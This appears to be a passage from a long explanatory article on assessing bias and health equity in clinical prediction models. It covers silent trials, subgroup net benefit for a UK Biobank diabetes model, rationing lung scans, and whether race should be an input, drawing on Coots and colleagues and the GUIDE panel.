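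Duke's data scientists tried two drafts of HEAAL on the sepsis model. The first had a separate list for each domain, which made them repeat analyses, so the designers rearranged it by decision point. The project manager judged the second draft demanding but manageable. These trials checked whether staff could follow the steps. It is still unknown whether hospitals that follow them do less harm.

### Silent trials and monitoring

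HEAAL's fifth decision point includes a silent trial, in which staff can't see the model's output. The trial shows whether the model works with records as they arrive, including any gaps. Hiding the output also keeps the model from influencing its own evaluation. Once staff respond to warnings, they order tests sooner, which changes when sepsis appears in the record.

Hospitals can also run a model silently after launch. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, Epic's older model kept running in the background after the new one took over, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, but its AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, which supports HEAAL's requirement that each hospital do its own tests.

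A silent trial alone would not expose a delayed label, because the same doctors would still be ordering the same tests late. The trial has to include one of the independent starting points described above. The next steps listed by Prizant and colleagues include physician review of cases, silent validation, and use at the bedside.

After launch, HEAAL has hospitals monitor the model's performance, the conditions in which staff use it, and health inequities between groups. For sepsis, hospitals could track the time from arrival to warning, the time from warning to antibiotics, and deaths, each by ethnicity. If a gap grows, the hospital has to update the model or withdraw it.

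The small number of cases is again a problem. Duke had 414 stays by Hispanic children over six and a half years, or about 16 every quarter. At that rate, collecting the 100 to 200 cases that early guidance recommended for testing a model would take between 19 months and three years. A hospital that waited for firm statistics could leave a harmful model running all that time, so it makes sense to review individual late warnings as well.

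### When the records make a useful model look bad

Kim and colleagues assess a model's test results separately from its effects on health, because the two can differ. A model may be equally accurate for two groups and still widen the health gap between them if the hospitals that serve one group lack the staff to follow up on the model's warnings. They also cite a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Reviewers judged that the plan to double-book those patients would worsen inequities.

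The opposite can happen when doctors miss a disease more often in one group, as with chronic kidney disease. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people in that group at a 10% threshold, and 80 of them have a recorded diagnosis. The net benefit is 80 − 920/9, or about −22 true positives, so the model seems to do harm. If another 40 of those flagged have the disease without a diagnosis, the true figure is 120 − 880/9, or about +22. Kim and colleagues conclude that the hospital can judge the effect on equity only after offering a proper examination to every patient the model flags. Those examinations cost money, but they would also find the 40 people whom doctors had missed.

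Overdiagnosis creates a different problem because some hospital records reflect biased decisions, such as when to restrain a patient or report suspected child abuse. A model can predict those decisions accurately without identifying what a family needs. For such uses, Kim and colleagues suggest responding to a high score with medical and social support to reduce these events in every group.

### How many hospitals check, and what smaller ones can do

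Roughly two thirds of US hospitals use predictive algorithms, Side Effects Public Media reports, but only about 60% test them for accuracy and less than half test them for bias. If those shares refer to the hospitals that use algorithms, more than a third of all US hospitals use them without testing for bias. Even fewer may check results by race, since a test for bias may look only at sex, age or insurance. In an earlier and much smaller survey in 2022, the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centres, and only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms. This usually depended on whether a particular leader cared about the issue.

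Part of the reason is the resources a full HEAAL review requires. It involves senior leaders, managers, clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and patients, along with a project manager and a clinician to lead the work. It also needs past and live patient records, the model's training data, local census data and interviews. Duke, which has its own data science institute, took two months to answer one question about one model. Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) concede in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* that most health organisations may be unable to make this investment.

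In the preprint of the HEAAL paper, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2023) add that hospitals worried about discrimination may avoid AI altogether, even when it would help their patients. They propose higher payments for tools that pass a rigorous review. They also fear that some hospitals will use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp" by choosing the patients or analyses that look best, so they suggest public registries of assessments, like those for clinical trials. They developed and tested HEAAL on models that hospitals had built themselves, but most hospitals buy theirs, and a buyer can complete many of the steps only if the vendor shares its training data.

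Smaller hospitals can use outside expertise. Sendak and colleagues point to telestroke programmes, in which specialist stroke centres support rural hospitals, and want similar networks for AI. Runquist offers a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems, with sample clauses for vendor contracts. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a free software package that compares a model's performance across groups. The package can return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a fail, which is often the correct result for a small group.

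A small hospital can also start by comparing how long patients in each group wait between arrival and a test order, the comparison that alarmed Duke's team. Staff can do this before they have a model, using only arrival times, test-order times and a reasonably accurate record of ethnicity or preferred language. If one group waits longer, the hospital has found a fault in its care that it can start to fix immediately, and it has a reason to ask any vendor how its model determines when a disease began.

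## A diabetes-prevention model: calculating net benefit for each ethnic group

Comparing waiting times can show that one group gets worse care before a model is introduced. Once developers have a model and patients with known outcomes, they can also calculate what the model adds for each group. Neither figure alone shows whether the model will make the groups' health more equal. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025) combine the two in one measure. Their 2024 preprint derives the measure and applies it to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes.

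The model is meant for doctors who can refer patients to a diet and exercise programme. It estimates the risk of developing diabetes within five years, and the decision threshold is 15%. The odds at that threshold are 0.15/0.85, so the harm of between five and six needless referrals equals the benefit of one correct referral.

### Why ordinary net benefit cannot compare groups

If doctors refer no one to a prevention programme, there are no true or false positives, so net benefit is zero in every group. But in the researchers' data, about 620 of every 10,000 Asian participants developed diabetes within five years, compared with 199 of every 10,000 white participants. A trial of one such programme found that it cut new cases by 58%. Referring no one could therefore leave up to 360 preventable cases per 10,000 Asian patients and up to 115 per 10,000 white patients, although net benefit is zero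 for both groups.

The formula has this limitation because statisticians designed it to choose between policies for the same patients. The number who would become ill without treatment is the same under every policy, so leaving it out doesn't affect the choice. But that number differs between groups, and leaving it out hides how much disease each group had to begin with.

Comparing a model's accuracy across racial groups doesn't show how much any group's health would improve. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, a separate study by Wang, Hong and colleagues, tested PREVENT, an American equation for heart disease risk, on 166,088 people. PREVENT ranked patients almost equally well within each racial group, scoring 0.777 for Black, 0.776 for white and 0.769 for Asian patients. When the study also included comparisons between patients from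 different groups, the results depended on the measure. Asian patients had the best score on a measure that uses the timing of heart disease (0.840, against 0.765 and 0.767 for the other two groups), but the worst on one that uses only whether it occurred (0.710, against 0.790 and 0.789).

### Deriving subgroup net benefit

The derivation starts by giving a value to each of the four possible results: a for a true positive, b for a false positive, c for a false negative and d for a true negative. The average value per patient is

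U = (a × TP + b × FP + c × FN + d × TN) / N

Now let π, the prevalence, be the share of the group that has the disease or will develop it without treatment. The number of false negatives is then πN − TP, and the number of true negatives is (1 − π)N − FP. Putting these into the equation gives

U = d − (d − c)π + [(a − c) × TP − (d − b) × FP] / N

Here a − c is the good that treatment does for someone who would otherwise be ill, and d − b is the harm it does to someone who would not. The threshold already sets the ratio between them, because (d − b)/(a − c) equals t/(1 − t). The equation becomes

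U = d − (d − c)π + (a − c)(TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

Ordinary net benefit keeps only the last term and uses a − c as its unit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues keep the term with π as well. They set the value of an untreated healthy person at 1 and of an untreated ill person at 0, so that d = 1 and c = 0. The result is the subgroup net benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + λ(TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

The new symbol λ is the treatment effect, (a − c)/(d − c). It is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes from a person who would otherwise have suffered all of it. A perfect treatment has a λ of 1 and a useless one 0. The researchers suggest using the relative reduction in risk from trials as λ, which is 0.58 for the diabetes programme.

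The first part of the formula, 1 − π, describes the group's health before anyone uses the model. The second part is the ordinary net benefit multiplied by λ. If doctors refer no one, the score is now 0.938 for Asian patients and 0.980 for white patients, which shows the difference in disease rates. The two parts are best read separately, since a group can have a high total score because few of its members get the disease, even if the model doesn't help them.

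### What the model did for each group

The data came from 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Of these people, 94.3% were white and 1.6% were Black. In British statistics, "Asian" usually means people of South Asian descent, a narrower group than the American category.

They built three versions of the model. The first left out ethnicity, the second included it as an input, and the third was a set of separate models, one per group. Each of these separate models was also trained on people outside its group, with more weight on those who most resembled the group's members. The third version did about as well as the second. The table gives the second version's results per 10,000 people. Its last column, calculated as λπ, is the most that any model could achieve by referring exactly the right people.

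| Group | People | New cases | sNB, no one referred | sNB with the model | Gain | Gain from a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 450,214 | 8,933 | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 | 115 |
| Other | 8,363 | 270 | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 | 186 |
| Black | 7,476 | 320 | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 | 248 |
| Asian | 10,303 | 640 | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 | 360 |

A gain of 55 is as good as preventing diabetes in 55 more people per 10,000 without burdening anyone else. It already includes a deduction for needless referrals. For example, 200 correct referrals and 595 needless ones would give a gain of 55, since 0.58 × (200 − 595 × 3/17) ≈ 55.

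Every group benefited, and the groups with the most diabetes benefited most. The gap between white and Asian participants shrank by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. That is a modest reduction, about a ninth of the original gap, but a model used only to choose whom to invite to a lifestyle programme could hardly do much more.

Some of the narrowing was almost automatic, because a group with more disease has more to gain from any decent model. The last column adjusts for this by showing each group's gain as a percentage of the possible gain. The model achieved 15% for Asian participants, 10% for Black participants and 6% for white participants, so it did relatively more for the groups with more diabetes even after adjusting for prevalence. This is probably because few white participants reached a predicted risk of 15%.

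Leaving out ethnicity reduced the net benefit for Asian participants by 32 per 10,000 (16 to 49), more than half of their gain. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, so some people whose true risk was above 15% had a predicted risk below it and were not referred. A calibration plot would also have shown the underestimate, but not the resulting loss of health. The case for including ethnicity is therefore fairly strong in this British example, though American models that use race have had more mixed effects.

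These figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting what a clinic would see. The researchers developed and tested the model on the same database, although they applied a statistical correction for this. UK Biobank's volunteers also tend to live in less deprived areas than the average British person. The measure treats recorded diagnoses as correct, so a group with more undiagnosed diabetes would appear healthier than it is.

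### An equal policy that harms everyone

For comparison, the researchers tested a "purely fair" policy, which refers 5% of people at random. It meets two of the best-known mathematical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to refer the same share of every group, regardless of who will develop diabetes, and the random policy refers 5% of each group on average. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in every group. The policy meets this too because, in each ethnic group, it refers on average 5% of the people who will develop diabetes and 5% of those who will not.

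It also narrows the gap between Asian and white participants, but only by harming both groups. Most of the people it refers would never have developed diabetes. With λ at 0.58, the formula gives a loss of about 30 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 44 for white participants, so the gap narrows by 14. The preprint reports 25, which matches a λ of 1. Health systems would call this policy absurd, yet it would pass an audit that checked only those two definitions.

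Less extreme versions do occur. In levelling down, a developer makes a model equal by worsening it for the group it served better, without improving it for the other. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite research that found this happening when developers impose strict equality. They would judge a model by how much it raises the score of the worst-off group. When places are unlimited, this aim doesn't conflict with helping everyone. The population's score is the average of the group scores, weighted by size, so using the best model for each group also gives the best score for the population.

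Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Researchers had devised only 19 of them for health care, and only subgroup net benefit measured clinical usefulness. They point out that even a perfectly accurate model can fail a test like demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. A perfect diabetes model would fail because it would flag 6.2% of Asian participants and 2.0% of white participants. Matos and colleagues recommend aiming for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of parity regardless of the consequences. They consider subgroup net benefit promising but say it needs more testing on real models.

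### When there are not enough places

If a programme can take only some of the people above the threshold, helping one group more means helping another less. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues work through this problem using a second model, which selects people for lung cancer scans. They compare fifths of the population ranked by deprivation rather than ethnic groups, but the method would be the same. The threshold is a 1.5% risk of lung cancer within six years, and λ is 0.20 because screening cuts deaths from the disease by about 20%.

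With no limit, the model selects 4.8% of people for a scan. If there are scans for only 3%, the health system could raise the threshold for everyone until 3% remain. This gives the largest total benefit if the predictions are accurate, because the value of scanning a person with risk r is proportional to (r − t)/(1 − t), where t is still 1.5%. A scan for someone with a 3% risk is worth three times as much as one for someone with a 2% risk. Alternatively, the health system could keep the threshold low in the most deprived fifth and raise it further elsewhere. Some scans would then go to people at lower risk, and the total benefit would fall.

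The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. For each pair, they calculated the benefit to the whole population and the score of the most deprived fifth, then discarded any pair that another pair beat on both. The remaining pairs form a trade-off curve, known as a Pareto front. Moving along this curve improves one measure only by reducing the other, so choosing a pair from it is a moral choice.

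With scans for 3% of people, moving from one end of the curve to the other raised the score of the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8. With scans for 1%, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. The researchers describe the overall differences as very small, but this understates the loss to the other four fifths. In the 3% case, the most deprived fifth has about 96,000 people, so it gains about 40 in the formula's units, while the whole population of 480,000 loses about 38. The other four fifths must therefore lose about 79, about twice what the most deprived fifth gains.

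A health system might still accept that rate. The most deprived fifth had 2.7 times as much lung cancer as the least deprived, and without a limit on scans the model improved the most deprived group's score by only 5.0 per 10,000, so most of this group's benefit depends on the choice of thresholds. The first steps away from the maximum total also tend to reduce it the least, because the people who lose scans have only slightly higher risk than those who gain them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues add that the health system could instead ease the conflict by paying for more scans.

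### When a true positive is worth more in one group

For the European heart-risk model SCORE2, allowing for the drugs' different effects in men and women did not reverse the pooled result. Wang and colleagues also give an invented example in which a difference in treatment effect between groups does reverse the pooled result. The example has two groups of 100,000 people, and half of each group has the disease. Without treatment, quality of life is 100 for a healthy person and 34 for an ill person. Treatment raises an ill person's quality of life to 94 in group 1 but only to 79 in group 2, so a true positive is worth 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2.

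Needless treatment harms a healthy person by 4 points in group 1 and 3 points in group 2. The ratio of harm to benefit is 1/15 in both groups, so both have the same threshold of 6.25%. The model correctly flags 90% of the ill people in group 1 and 98% in group 2, and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy people in each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, treat everyone | 0.4667 | 0.4667 | 0.4667 |
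| Net benefit, use the model | 0.4493 | 0.4893 | 0.4693 |
| Average quality of life, treat everyone | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 |
| Average quality of life, use the model | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 |

The model has the higher pooled net benefit, but treating everyone gives a higher total quality of life, which is what the decision is supposed to improve. The paper calculates this total by adding the two group averages, which gives 183 for treating everyone and 182.98 for the model. The rankings differ because pooled net benefit counts a true positive as one unit in both groups, although it is worth a third more in group 1.

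Wang and colleagues explain this with the wine importer from the guide to decision curves, who had to convert euros into dollars. Suppose the importer loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June, a profit of $10,000. If gold costs $92 a gram in March and $108 in June, the loss is worth about 2,600 grams and the gain only about 2,300, so the importer is poorer when measured in gold. Converting harms into benefits within each group is like exchanging euros for dollars within each month, and it doesn't guarantee that a unit of benefit is worth the same in every group.

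The difference in the total is tiny because the example is meant to show that a reversal is possible. The effect on each group matters more here. The model makes group 1 worse off by 1.04 points and group 2 better off by 1.02, which no pooled figure shows in either unit. Treating everyone in group 1 and using the model in group 2 would raise the overall average to 92.01, higher than using either policy for both groups.

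Reversals are more likely when the groups are similar in size and the value of treatment differs greatly between them. A small minority can seldom reverse the total, however badly the model works for that group, as in the example of the invented hospital.

Subgroup net benefit handles the example correctly if each group has its own λ, here 60/66 and 45/66. But its unit is the harm of untreated disease, d − c, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same problem returns if this harm differs between groups. For instance, untreated diabetes might do more damage in a group that gets worse care for its complications.

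The diabetes study used a single λ of 0.58 for all four groups. Every group gained compared with referring no one, so unequal treatment effects could not turn the total gain into a loss as long as the 15% threshold was right for each group. But they could greatly change one group's result. Suppose the programme worked half as well for Asian patients, perhaps because its advice did not suit what they ate, while needless referrals did as much harm as before. The right threshold for them would rise from 15% to 26%. With the 200 correct and 595 needless referrals imagined above, the gain of 55 would become a loss of 3. Whether the programme works equally well in each group therefore matters at least as much as the model's accuracy, and only trials with enough people from each group can settle it.

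### How far to trust results for small groups

The study had 320 new cases among Black participants, more than the 100 to 200 that early guidance recommended for testing a model. The results for small groups are still imprecise. The gain of 11 per 10,000 in the "other" group amounts to about 16 true positives among 8,363 people, after subtracting the penalty for needless referrals, so a few different diagnoses would change it noticeably.

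Leaving out ethnicity lowered net benefit for Asian participants by an estimated 32, with a confidence interval of 16 to 49, based on 10,303 people. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With a tenth as many people, the same estimate would have had an interval of roughly −20 to 84, and the researchers could not have said whether including ethnicity helped or harmed. Halving the original interval would take about 41,000 Asian participants. A database with UK Biobank's ethnic mix would need nearly two million people to include that many, so recruiting more people from the smaller groups would be far cheaper.

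Small samples also produce differences that aren't real. If a model serves all groups equally and an evaluator makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. This is the best argument for starting with the whole population, as Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg advised in their 2017 letter. They were replying to Kerr and colleagues, who had pointed out that prevalence and suitable thresholds can differ between subgroups.

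Notably, Van Calster and Steyerberg co-wrote the reply by Wang and colleagues. Drug trials also focus on an average effect, which remains correct even if the drug helps some patients more than others. Pooled net benefit, however, can point to the wrong policy for the population when the value of treatment varies. Evaluators therefore need the subgroup results to check the pooled conclusion, even if they are not interested in the subgroups themselves.

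An evaluator can combine the two positions by starting with the pooled result and then reporting every important group with its confidence interval, without treating a wide interval as proof of either harm or equality. A negative score for a group suggests harm, but the hospital may not have to abandon the model for that group. According to Wang and colleagues, an adequately calibrated model should do no worse than treating everyone or no one, so the first response is to recalibrate the model if the hospital has the data.

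A finding of "no difference" needs as much care. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a young child with a fever has a urinary infection. They argue that net benefit depends only on a model's predictions and ignores attitudes to risk, so they built a full decision tree covering urine tests, antibiotics and drug resistance. A version of the calculator without race detected infections more equally in Black children and other children. The difference in expected outcomes between the groups also fell, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but Anderson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.44 for this change and conclude that outcomes did not become fairer.

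That conclusion is too firm. The comparison of test recommendations covered only 112 Black children, and the estimated gap more than halved. The paper also reports the change as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which is hard to reconcile with such a high p-value. The decision tree also has a weakness, because Anderson and colleagues derived the value of each outcome from what insurers or patients might pay, and the care-management algorithm showed that cost can be a very poor measure of health.

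Better planning would avoid some of these problems. Matos and colleagues found that studies of fairness rarely report confidence intervals and that little work addresses sample size. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point to two methods that could help. One, from Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, estimates how much net benefit a hospital can expect to gain from further data, which would make it less likely to choose the wrong policy. If the expected gain is high for a small group, the hospital has a reason to collect more records from that group before deciding. The other, from Riley, Collins and colleagues, calculates the sample size needed to develop a model, based on how precise each person's predicted risk needs to be. A developer could apply it to each ethnic group in turn, instead of assuming that a large total sample is enough.

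Hospitals can also combine their records. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that the larger samples can make subgroup analysis meaningful. It adds that important differences between subgroups may call for adjusting the model for a subgroup or using a different model for it. Evaluators should still check each hospital separately, as the audit of breast-tumour software showed.

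### Race combined with sex or age

A model can work reasonably well on average for Black patients and for women, but poorly for Black women. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) looked for such patterns in a model that predicts which American patients will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The model identified 69% of the Black patients who needed surgery and 61% of the white patients, a gap of 8 percentage points. Grouping patients by sex as well as race widened the gap to 33 points, because the average for white patients had hidden both the highest rate and the lowest. The model identified 78% of the white women who needed surgery, 72% of the Black men, 66% of the Black women and 45% of the white men.

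The four test groups behind these percentages were small, with 130 to 247 members each. If about 19% of each group needed surgery, as in the full sample, that is only 24 to 46 patients per group. Souligne and Subbian also ran a test that shuffled the group labels at random, and it could not distinguish the gaps from chance. They warn against taking this as proof of fairness, because the test has little power when race and sex are only weakly related to the outcome.

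Even in UK Biobank, groups quickly become small when characteristics are combined. The diabetes study included 3,144 Black men. If they developed diabetes at the same rate as Black participants overall, about 135 of them did, and dividing the men into three age bands would leave about 45 cases in each. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to concentrate on combinations with a known history of unequal health rather than test every possible one. Choosing those combinations before seeing the results also reduces the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

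## Statins, breast cancer drugs and lung scans: does including race help each group?

In the British diabetes model, including ethnicity accounted for more than half of the Asian participants' gain. But KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, and newer equations for lung and kidney function leave race out. Whether patients gain or lose from removing race depends on how many decisions change and how much each change matters.

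Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated the benefits and harms for three American models. They compared versions that use the patient's race as an input (race-aware) with versions that do not (race-unaware). The models are traditional statistical equations, but the reasoning applies to any model that predicts a risk.

### How the study removed race

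The heart model, the pooled cohort equations, estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. American guidelines at the time recommended a statin at a risk of 7.5% or higher. The other two estimate the risk of cancer within five years. Doctors can offer tamoxifen or raloxifene, drugs that lower the chance of breast cancer, to women with a risk of at least 1.67%, and lung scans to people who have smoked and have a risk of at least 2%.

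The researchers lacked the data to train new models without race, so they averaged race out of the existing ones. They calculated each person's risk four times, changing only the race to white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Then they took a weighted average, in which each group's weight was its share of the people with the same other characteristics:

P(disease | X) = Σ P(disease | X, race r) × P(race r | X)

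X stands for everything else in the model, such as age and smoking, and the sum runs over the four groups. Suppose that smokers of a certain age have a lung cancer risk of 2.2% if they are white, 2.8% if Black, 1.4% if Asian and 1.0% if Hispanic, and that these groups make up 70%, 10%, 5% and 15% of such smokers. The race-unaware risk is then 2.04% for all of them. This is nearly right for the white smokers, because they make up most of the average, but far too low for the Black smokers. It is about twice the true risk for the Hispanic smokers, who would qualify for a scan they don't need.

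The real predictions had similar faults. If the race-aware risks are correct, the averaged predictions underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. They overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer, and Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer. They were about right for white people for all three diseases.

### What the better predictions were worth

To value a decision, Coots and colleagues gave the benefit of intervening in someone with the disease (or who will develop it) a value of 1, and subtracted a cost c from every intervention. The cost covers money, side effects and time off work. An intervention is therefore worth 1 − c for a person with the disease and −c for a person without it. For someone with risk r, the expected value is

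r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

A patient at the decision threshold t should be indifferent, so this value is zero and c equals t. A statin is therefore worth 0.015 to a patient with a 9% risk, which is 1.5 percentage points above the threshold. Summing these values over all patients gives the ordinary net benefit multiplied by 1 − t, so the two scales barely differ at these thresholds.

The table gives values per 10,000 people. The baseline is the value of using the race-unaware model instead of never intervening.

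| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without race | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra gain from including race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| People whose recommendation stays the same | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Group that gains most | Black | Asian | Hispanic |

For heart disease, the benefit of including race is equivalent to giving statins, with no added harm, to two more people per 10,000 who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke. Statins prevent fewer than half of these events, so this amounts to less than one heart attack or stroke prevented per 10,000 people. By the first measure, no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

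The gains are small partly because few people are near a threshold. Race might move a patient's heart risk from 15% to 18%, but the recommendation is a statin either way. Patients whose recommendation does change also gain little, because the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance near the threshold. A gain of 2.0 per 10,000, shared among the 2% whose statin recommendation changes, is 0.01 each, so their risks are on average only one percentage point from the 7.5% threshold. The same calculation gives about a third of a percentage point for lung cancer and a sixth for breast cancer.

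### How scarcity changes the answer

These results assume that everyone above the threshold can have the intervention. If the intervention is rationed, for example because there are too few places for scans, capacity sets the cutoff instead.

Suppose a Black patient has a true heart risk of 14% and a white patient has a true risk of 11.5%. A model that ignores race estimates their risks at 11.5% and 12%. If there are plenty of statins, these errors do no harm, because both estimates are above the 7.5% treatment threshold and both patients get the drug. If only one course of treatment is left, it goes to the white patient, whose estimated risk is higher. The Black patient then misses a treatment worth 6.5 points, while the white patient gets one worth 4.

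Coots and colleagues tested a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample, could have statins. Including race then added about 80 per 10,000 to a baseline of about 533 for Black patients. More recommendations changed, and each change mattered more because the patients were further from the point of indifference. For breast cancer, scarcity made little difference.

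The figure of 80 is the benefit to Black patients, not to the whole population, since some of the places would come from white, Hispanic and Asian patients at lower risk. It may also be somewhat too high as an estimate of the benefit from better rationing, because both versions of the model used the same 12% cutoff, whereas in a real shortage the number of places is fixed. The version without race averages risk across groups, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. The race-aware version may therefore put more people above 12%, and part of the gain may come from treating more people.

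Statins are not scarce, but other treatments can be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states developed race-aware scores to allocate scarce treatments. When a treatment is scarce, a hospital has to work out who would lose access as well as who would gain it. It therefore can't apply an assessment made for a plentiful treatment to a scarce one, or the reverse, even if the model and the patients are the same. If a plentiful treatment runs short, the hospital has to repeat the assessment.

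### Are the assumptions sound?

The study treats the race-aware models as correct, which is hardest to defend for heart disease. The pooled cohort equations have separate versions for Black and white patients only, and doctors use the white version for everyone else. The equations also tend to overestimate risk. Their replacement gives estimates about 40% to 50% lower, according to a pocket version of the new guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*. The baseline of 388 is therefore probably too high, and the gain of 2.0 could be wrong in either direction. The breast cancer figures are also rough. The survey did not ask about relatives with the disease, so the researchers assigned family history at random, using national rates for each racial group.

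They also assumed that an intervention does equal good for everyone who needs it. They partly checked this by age and found that both versions of each model picked people of nearly the same ages, so giving more weight to younger patients would not change the result much. Differences by race are a more serious problem. Coots and colleagues note that Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but have a 40% higher death rate from it. If preventing a case were worth 40% more to Black women and the drugs had the same downsides for them, the right threshold for them would fall from 1.67% to about 1.2%. A single threshold of 1.67% would then miss some Black women who should be offered the drugs, whether or not the model included race.

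Averaging could exaggerate the value of race. A developer who trained a new model could partly replace race with other information, such as kidney function or neighbourhood deprivation. If the label is biased, a race-aware model learns the false differences between groups and can make the bias worse.

None of this undermines the main argument, which follows from what a threshold means, but the argument does not guarantee that the gain from including race is always tiny. In the British diabetes study, which set no limit on places, including ethnicity produced a gain of 32 per 10,000 for Asian participants, nearly twice the largest gain that Coots and colleagues found. Diabetes rates in the British study differed so much between groups that ethnicity could move more people across the threshold.

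### The dispute over race as an input

Most objections to using race concern its effects outside the calculation. Many people think it is wrong in principle to treat two otherwise identical patients differently because of race. Putting race in an equation beside blood pressure and cholesterol can also suggest that racial groups differ by nature, an idea with a long and ugly history in medicine. Patients may trust their doctors less as a result, although there is no direct evidence of this.

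A practical objection to including race is that racial categories are crude. A model with one number for "Black" applies it equally to a recent immigrant from Ghana and to someone whose family has lived in Alabama for two centuries. Errors in recorded race would also reduce the gain from including it, and Coots and colleagues did not allow for them.

The argument for including race is that patients at equal risk should get equal treatment. Race can reflect causes of disease that are missing from the patient's record, including the effects of racism, and a model without it makes predictions closer to the majority's average. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, a 2026 study, kept Black race in its model for this reason. Over three years, 35.9% of the Black patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of the white patients.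 Leaving race out would have lowered the prediction for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points, a fifth of the gap between the groups, so the other inputs presumably captured most of the difference.

The strength of each side's case depends on the decision. When every patient above the threshold can have a statin, a health system could reasonably give up the small gain from including race, a few units per 10,000, to avoid the social harms. When places are scarce, leaving race out can give them to people at lower risk, and the harm to Black patients becomes much harder to dismiss.

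### What the GUIDE panel recommends

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed consensus on the question. Its panel of 14 experts met five times between November 2020 and November 2021, heard from two groups of patients, and adopted 31 statements, each supported by at least 75% of those voting.

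The panel distinguishes shared decisions from decisions about rationed care by what the patient wants from the prediction. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy wants an accurate estimate because an error in either direction could hurt him, whereas a patient waiting for a transplant wants a prediction that moves him up the list, even if it is inaccurate.

For shared decisions, developers may include race only if it passes three tests:

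- It adds information that they could not get from other available data.
- The effect is statistically robust.
- The effect is large enough to change the decision for some patients.

The last test is weak. Race changed the recommendation for 2% to 5% of people in all three models that Coots and colleagues studied, so all three could pass it, yet the benefit was slight. Ladin and colleagues recognise this problem. Citing earlier work by Coots on diabetes, they say that a race-unaware model may often be preferable for shared decisions even if it is less accurate. (Two researchers, David Kent and Sharad Goel, are co-authors of both papers, so the two are not fully independent.)

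For rationed decisions, the panel says that the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether it reduces disparities. Its example is a model of diabetes risk in 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes, among whom the risk was about 35% higher for Black patients than for white patients. If a lifestyle programme took the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would, according to the paper, make up 31% of those chosen if the model omitted race and 51% if it included race. The jump is so large that these figures may instead be the percentage of all Black patients who would be chosen.

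The rule is harder to apply to lung scans. If scans were scarce, a race-aware model would move Black patients up the list and move Hispanic and Asian patients, whose risk is lower, down. That would reduce one disparity in lung cancer but take scans away from two other minority groups. The panel has no formula for such cases. It recommends an open process in which the people affected have a say and can appeal.

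Whether or not developers include race, the panel wants them to explain their reasons, test the model in each racial group and have clinicians tell patients when a model uses race. It also warns that its advice reflects American conditions. France, for instance, restricts the collection of data on race, so French hospitals could hardly follow the advice.

### PREVENT, a heart-risk model without race

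The largest test of leaving race out is now under way in heart disease. In 2023 the American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations, which drop race, add kidney function and include an optional measure of neighbourhood deprivation. They cover ages 30 to 79. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a 2026 review, reports that the developers used data on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

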